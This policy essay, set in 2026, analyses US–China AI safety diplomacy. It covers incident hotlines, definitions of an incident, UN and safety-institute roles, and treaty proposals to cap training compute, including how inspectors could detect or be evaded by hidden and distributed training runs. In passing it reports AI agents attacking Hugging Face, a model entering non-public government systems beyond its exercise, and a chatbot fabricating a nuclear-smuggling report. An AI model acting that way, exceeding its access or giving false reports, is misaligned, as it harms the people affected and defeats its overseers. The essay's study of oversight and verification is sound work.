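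The two channels also carry different kinds of information. Johnson was explaining the presence of aircraft that the Soviet navy could already see. A government may not know that a foreign AI system has escaped control, so the warning has to report the escape and explain why it happened.

A crisis line also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work may do more to prevent a war than the AI channel, because soldiers would have to respond to a suspected attack before anyone knew whether AI had caused it.

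### Why silence may pay

A warning reveals that a company has lost control of a model, and perhaps what the model can do. Let q be the chance that the rival would discover the incident anyway. Let a be the chance that it would then mistake the incident for an attack, b the chance of the same mistake after a warning, M the damage from that mistake and R the cost of revealing the incident. Warning the rival is worthwhile if:

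q × a × M > b × M + R

Suppose M is 100, a is 30%, b is 5% and R is 4. The expected loss is then 9 from a warning and 30q from silence, where q is the chance that the rival would find out anyway. A government should therefore warn its rival only if q is more than 30%. A failure inside one company's data centre would probably stay secret, even if it held the most useful lessons about loss of control.

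The Soviet Union behaved much like this after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. It announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. But many AI failures would leave no trace abroad, unlike radiation, which crosses borders and sets off alarms.

Punishing silence, as Yuyuan Tantian suggests, would work only if the other side could detect it. Making it less risky to give a warning looks more practical. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them, and doing so usually spares them a penalty from the aviation regulator. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree to report an incident's effects without technical details, and not to use reports as grounds for sanctions. According to EconoTimes, Kyle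 Chan of the Brookings Institution has said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder this.

### Which events would count

The definition of an incident determines whether Washington would have had to tell China about the 2026 attacks on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two other cases from that year show how much the answer can change with the definition.

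In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. In the other case, which Wang recounts from a CNN report, American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when a senior analyst spotted the mistake.

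| Possible definition | Hugging Face attacks | Australian service | Chinese cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system acts without its developer's permission | Yes | Probably | No, because it only wrote a false report |
| AI threatens the national security of the country receiving the warning | Probably not | No, because Australia has no place in the channel | Yes |
| AI causes harm, or nearly does, in another country or to its property | Only if it affected foreign users | Yes | Yes |

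The second definition, which is closest to the American proposal, would leave out the Hugging Face attacks, even though they were a warning about loss of control that China could have used. The first would leave out the cargo ship incident, which came closest to causing a clash between the two armed forces. A useful definition would have to cover both kinds of event.

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned New York talks. CNN published its report on the cargo ship case two days before the talks, and Wang suggests from this timing that the case led to the channel. CNN's report may have added urgency, but it can't have started talks that were already planned.

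An incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be more useful, but it would require both governments to impose duties on their companies, which Trump has resisted.

### The American and Chinese positions on global rules

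The White House wants talks with China but not international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. On October 2, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported both Trump's refusal and the voluntary Accord with American companies.

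The United States has clear reasons for this position. As the leading country, it would give up the most under a rule that treats everyone equally, and in most UN bodies its vote counts no more than any other. International regulators can be slow, and inspections could expose American secrets. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump also dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. These are serious objections to a global regulator, but they are much weaker against a shared definition of an incident, which would give nobody control over American companies.

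Xi has repeatedly called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and his government described the new dialogue as an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Coordination also serves China's interests. China is four to nine months behind the United States, so it loses less from common limits, and international forums let it present itself as more responsible than Washington. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the developing world, where Chinese companies hope to find users.

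Xi may be sincere, since a party that wants to control everything in its country has good reason to fear a machine it can't control. But calling for coordination has required little of China so far, and Beijing has not publicly offered to let foreigners inspect its developers. Each side thinks the other may be using safety to slow it down. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times, for example, suspect that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race.

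### The UN, the safety institutes and autonomous weapons

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, neither of which can regulate anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is to publish a yearly summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other groups. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel could be useful if Washington and Beijing each trusted its account of a danger more than the other government's, but it will have to rely largely on what companies choose to disclose.

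China has proposed its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, and China has offered to host the headquarters in Shanghai. The plan emphasises sharing AI with developing countries as well as safety. The organisation could help countries that can't afford American models, but it couldn't limit the most advanced systems unless the United States joined.

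The network of AI safety institutes has fewer members and more technical skill. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, launched it in 2024 to develop common ways of testing models. China isn't a member. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, their results gave a clearer picture of the model's hacking ability than its popularity with users had. They could run these tests only because Moonshot had published the model. To test closed models, institutes need developers to give them access.

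The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on military AI, which have endorsed human control over critical military technology (GCSP, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, 2026). At the third conference, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, and a group of government experts has been working on a draft text. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and the forum works by consensus, so either could block a treaty. A useful text would have to define human control in detail, which Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding did not do.

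### What middle powers can influence

Middle powers are states with some international weight but no AI industry to match the American or Chinese one. Some have enormous potential leverage because they supply the chip industry. The Netherlands is home to the chipmaking-machine company ASML, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory in advanced AI chips, and Japan supplies essential materials for chip factories. These three countries have used their leverage mainly against China, often under American pressure. They are unlikely to withhold chips or machines to make Washington negotiate, because they rely on the United States for their defence and American law applies to many of their products.

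Middle powers have more freedom to provide services that both Washington and Beijing might accept. Singapore has good relations with each and could host technical talks. Britain's government testers have experience with both American and Chinese models, though China may consider them too close to Washington. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports a light international compact based on shared definitions of extreme risks. Middle powers could draft those definitions before the two rivals agree on anything larger.

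The European Union can also use its market to impose rules on developers based elsewhere. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models sold in the EU to report serious incidents to a European office. The law defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model that escaped control without causing harm would not count. The duty also doesn't cover a model that a company keeps entirely to itself.

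European officials could send Washington and Beijing a short notice of each serious incident they learn about. If either government tried to hide an incident, its rival would then be more likely to find out anyway. Each would therefore have less to gain by keeping quiet, even if the two never agreed on their own definition of a serious incident.

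## Proposed treaties: limits, inspection and joint development

Several groups want governments to go beyond warning each other about incidents and agree on which kinds of AI nobody may build. Such an agreement would need a limit both sides can measure, inspectors who can catch a violation in time, and a reason for the country that is ahead to stop.

### What the proposals would forbid

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent scientists faith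 leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans took a similar view. But the statement isn't binding, and no leading developer paused after more than 30,000 people signed the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

In November 2025 the research institute MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would ban AI training above set amounts of computation. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Any training run above 10²² would need approval. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training a new model with that much computation, although people could keep using existing models.

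According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would form a council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join later. A technical body would track chips and inspect data centres. Members could answer a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, a limited attack on a facility developing superintelligence. The proposal's predecessor, a draft titled *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also compared the danger from AI with nuclear war.

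A national law could come before a treaty. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence in the United States but has not passed Congress. It proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes the ban as permanent and a wider pause on advanced AI as temporary.

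The bill covers much more than its title suggests. It counts a system as superintelligent if it matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual definition of AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, this wording could cover models already on sale.

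Other proposals would limit how fast companies advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits on their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In its example, the share of a company's compute spent on such research falls from 66% to 20%.

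| Proposal | What it forbids | Who takes part | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Individual signatories | Nobody | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | The United States and China, then other states | A technical body, the council and member states | A unanimous amendment; any state can leave after 12 months' notice |
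| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | The United States | A new federal department and the courts | The pause ends once the department has rules and reviews; the ban has no end date |
| Limits on loss | Crossing a limit too early | AI companies | Each company | Each limit lifts when safety work reaches a milestone |
| Limits on research compute | Using more than an agreed share to improve AI | AI companies | Auditors, if the companies agree | Whatever date or test the parties choose |

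Only MIRI's draft treaty deals directly with a rival that refuses to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the agreement covered only those two countries, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. The Sanders–Casar bill would instruct American officials to seek an international ban, but its domestic pause wouldn't depend on one.

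### How inspectors could check a limit

Inspectors could start with AI chips, which few companies make. Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology. They would still need to combine several methods, because each one misses something.

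| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that left a factory but never reached a declared site | Who owns how much compute | Partly, through export licences and company reports |
| Power, heat and network signs | Large undeclared data centres, and heavy traffic between sites | Locations and rough size | Yes for large sites, but small ones are easy to miss |
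| Data-centre inspection | Missing or undeclared chips in a known building | Layout, security and perhaps customers | The skills exist, but no treaty gives foreign inspectors access |
| Checks on the chips | Whether a chip is training a model or answering users | Code and data, unless the device reports only a result | In early development |
| Workload logs | How much compute goes to research | Research plans and methods | Companies keep internal records, which outsiders rarely see |
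| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Anything the researcher knows | Some national protections, but no joint channel |

If six methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project and failed independently, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). But they wouldn't fail independently, because a chip missing from the register is also out of reach of data-centre inspectors, chip checks and workload logs. To find it, governments would have to rely on spies, power-use data and people willing to talk.

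Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones. They doubt voluntary declarations would be enough, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips. Their treaty would let members request challenge inspections, in which neutral inspectors visit a declared site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar provision, but no member used it in the first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another government without proof is politically risky.

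Protecting secrets is a harder problem than giving inspectors access. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any monitored run on site, and the developer would have to report its code and data. Secret algorithms may provide a lead of years, so American companies would be giving away one of their best assets.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows a possible compromise. Although Anthropic redacted the public report, METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the missing parts. A treaty could let inspectors see sensitive material inside a secure building and take away only a short conclusion. Chinese officials would still have to trust that the inspectors remembered nothing useful, when even one idea could be enough for a good engineer.

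Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could eventually help to monitor arms control agreements. An AI inspector could read all of a company's code, report whether the company broke the rules and then be deleted. But the US and Chinese governments would both have to trust the inspector, which is difficult when nobody can rule out hidden loyalties in a model.

In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into both armies and businesses. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military systems recognisable through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if governments bought only from members. The cartel could make the military balance easier to see, but a civilian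 research model can also escape control.

### Finding a run of 10²⁶ operations

A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 32,000 such chips 90 days. Each chip uses perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run would draw 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes.

MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The table shows what inspectors would have to find at different limits, and how long a single cluster of 16 would take.

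| Operations | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Time with 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 495 years |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 50 years |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 450 kilowatts | 5 years |
| 10²³ | 32 | 45 kilowatts | 6 months |
| 10²² | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts | 18 days |

A single site with 32,000 chips would be hard to hide from satellites and power companies. But even a register that was 99% complete could miss enough chips for a secret run, since 32,000 is only 0.6% of the total in a country with five million such chips.

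Splitting training across several sites weakens its physical signs. Each site would draw 4.5 megawatts if there were ten, no more than many factories, and 450 kilowatts if there were 100. The sites would have to exchange results, which slows training and creates network traffic. Sending a full update for a trillion-parameter model takes about 11 minutes over a 25-gigabit-per-second line, assuming two bytes per parameter. Developers can reduce that traffic by compressing updates or sending them less often. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research on training across many sites and treats linked chips as one cluster.

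A low limit leaves more room to catch a violator before they build a dangerous system. If danger begins at 10²⁶ operations, a limit of 10²⁴ leaves a hundredfold margin, while a limit of 10²⁶ leaves none. A low limit may be harder to police, since somebody could break the 10²⁴ limit in 90 days with 20 clusters of 16 chips and about $10 million, but the resulting model might resemble ones that already exist.

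Better algorithms use up that margin. If training needs D operations to become dangerous today, the limit is T, and efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a legal run becomes dangerous after:

t = log(D/T) / log(g)

A hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, and 2.6 years if it grows sixfold, as a newer estimate suggests. Nobody knows the dangerous level of compute, and it may be lower than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) points out that most of Anthropic's frontier models now take no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, often considerably less, and fears that this undermines treaties based on compute. Another user replied that the largest models probably took more. Even so, a limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. If the dangerous level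 is 3 × 10²⁵, MIRI's margin lasts under two years at sixfold growth.

A country could cheat even faster by openly expelling the inspectors, because it would keep its chips. With a million H100s it could in principle do 10²⁶ operations in three days and 10²⁷ in a month, long before the 12 months' notice required by the treaty ran out. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries far more time to react, perhaps a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. This makes the treaty more acceptable, but enforcing it would depend on governments responding within days.

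### Limits on research and on AI that improves AI

Because efficiency gains weaken any limit on compute, MIRI would also restrict research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. A ban would also be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since an algorithm can begin as a few lines on a whiteboard. Interviews would detect organised programmes more easily than a small group of friends working together.

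A limit on pretraining loss avoids part of the problem because it doesn't become outdated merely because pretraining gets more efficient. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next. Loss falls when a model predicts better, whether the improvement comes from more chips or a better algorithm.

But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could stop at the agreed loss and still use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable. Loss also depends on the text used for the test, so rivals would need to use the same text and find a way to keep it out of the training data. For now, loss looks more useful as one measurement in an agreement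 than as the only limit.

An agreement could instead target AI that designs its successors with little human help, the step that governments fear most. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company has begun to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams. These measurements are useful, but a limit based on them would need a precise definition, because an engineer who approves a hundred AI-designed experiments each morning without reading them has still formally made every decision.

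Dean and Larsen propose measuring the compute used for research rather than who had the ideas. Each company would log the purpose, user and chip hours of every job. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat ordinary logs, but that extra audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a developer with 300,000 chips could hide 18,000 of them, enough for 10²⁶ operations in just over five months. The audits might therefore be able to confirm a general slowdown but not rule out a single dangerous run.

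### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations that June. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after this system was working.

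Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and set up controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

Each government proposed the sequence of steps that was safer for itself. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Stalin probably wanted a bomb in any case, and historians have questioned how much Washington wanted a deal. Even so, the episode is a reason not to expect a leading country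 to give up its lead before inspections have been shown to work.

Limiting AI would in some ways require less of the United States than giving up its atomic bombs would have. Nobody has superintelligence, so the United States would give up the prospect of a decisive advantage rather than a weapon it already had. Its lead over China is only four to nine months, and it could keep using its present models. But it would be limiting its most valuable industry, whereas atomic bombs were not sold commercially.

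The leading country also has some protection against cheating that the follower lacks. If the United States were six months ahead when both countries stopped, and inspectors took three months to discover a secret project, China could cheat at the old pace and still be three months behind when it was caught. The same cheating by the United States would extend its lead to nine months. China would therefore need faster detection than the United States, even though intrusive inspections might embarrass its government more. This protection would disappear if AI sped up research tenfold, because a secret project could then make 30 months' progress in three.

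Small steps would reduce what either side could lose. The two governments could first declare their largest data centres, then let inspectors count the chips, and only then stop the largest training runs. The country that is ahead might also have to offer more. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and both accepted inspectors on their territory. Both already had large nuclear arsenals by then, so neither gave up its security by disarming first.

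### Building it together

A halt does not settle who would eventually build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits only once a cautious, globally monitored project existed to build it. Supporters of joint development hope that sharing such a project from the start would remove the reason to race.

One model for joint development is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that 12 countries founded in 1954. Its members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A joint AI laboratory could publish its safety research, but publishing a method for building superintelligence would help anyone trying to build it secretly. The laboratory would need the security of a weapons programme while employing scientists from rival countries. The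 United States and China can each afford to develop frontier AI on their own, so saving money would be a weak reason to join.

Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, gave its leading member more control than the others. The American company Comsat started with about 61% of the investment and managed the system. Other countries got access to satellites they couldn't yet build, and under the permanent rules of 1973 no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. A similar AI consortium might let the United States start with a majority share and lose it gradually. But the model has worked better for binding allies to a leader than for ending a rivalry. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for decades and helped to found a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

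A less ambitious bargain would guarantee a share of the benefits to states that held back. Kreps and colleagues list technology-sharing agreements among the ways to make an attack less attractive. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is 0.2 behind its rival would pause alongside it only if it thought catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Guaranteeing that state 30% of the winner's gains would lower the threshold to 2.2 times.

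But this promise runs into the commitment problem, because the winner could refuse to share. States that hold back would therefore want benefits in advance, such as access to chips and current models, or a technical veto. Engineers could split the key to a model's encrypted parameters so that the model would run only if both governments supplied their parts. That would protect the stored copy, but a copy stolen while the model was running would need no key. A joint laboratory for safety tests and verification looks more practical for now than a joint superintelligence.

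### Who would pay for a halt

Many countries would see a treaty run by Washington and Beijing as a way to keep them behind. MIRI's draft would let only members own large clusters of AI chips, and either founding power could veto changes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also divided countries into two classes, those with nuclear weapons and those without. It promised the second group peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament. Most countries joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and leave room for more states on the council.

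China, for its part, would object that the United States has better existing models and, with its larger stock of compute, could run more copies of them. Americans could answer that they were giving up the chance to extend their lead. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A fair deal might have to loosen American chip controls for monitored data centres, where inspectors could check how Chinese companies used the chips.

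The same inspections could strengthen an authoritarian state, because officials would track researchers and decide which large models anyone could train. Scher and colleagues reply that if development continues on its present course, superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. That would be far worse but may never happen, whereas the treaty would give officials new powers as soon as it took effect. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting inspectors to large clusters and listed research, and by letting people challenge the inspectors' decisions in court.

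A halt would also delay cures and cheaper goods. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about 62 million preventable deaths. Counting only people alive today, cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 82 million lives on average, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than about 0.76 points. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than about 3.8 points.

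People who put the risk of extinction near 10% could reasonably accept either figure if they thought ten years would make superintelligence much safer, but people who put it at 0.1% could not. MIRI's draft would still allow specialised AI for medicine and science, so waiting would mean giving up fewer benefits. But the plan depends on researchers being able to make good use of the time, and a ban on advanced models might deprive them of the systems they most need to study.

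### Reaching an agreement in time

The first American–Soviet treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, START, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If AI efficiency tripled every year for nine years, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability would fall by a factor of almost 20,000, so any limit written at the start would be useless by the end. MIRI's draft tries to avoid this by letting the technical body update most definitions. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without the council's approval.

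Political opposition is a bigger obstacle to a treaty than the difficulty of drafting one. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman asked the Security Council in September for international safeguards. Amodei wanted common standards for testing and a way to verify what models can do. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put safety standards at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027.

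Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for the treaty, so they propose smaller steps first. The United States and China would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then warn each other of major training runs. Later, they would test inspections together before accepting limits. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, according to Roll Call.

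The Cold War offers a useful model for the tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear explosions, but for years they disagreed about how to measure them. In 1988 each let the other's scientists set up instruments at one of its test sites and measure an explosion there. The treaty took effect in 1990.

American and Chinese engineers could hold a similar exercise in which each side hides a forbidden training run among ordinary jobs in its own data centre and lets the other's inspectors look for it. A practice run of 10²⁴ operations would take 320 chips three months and cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.
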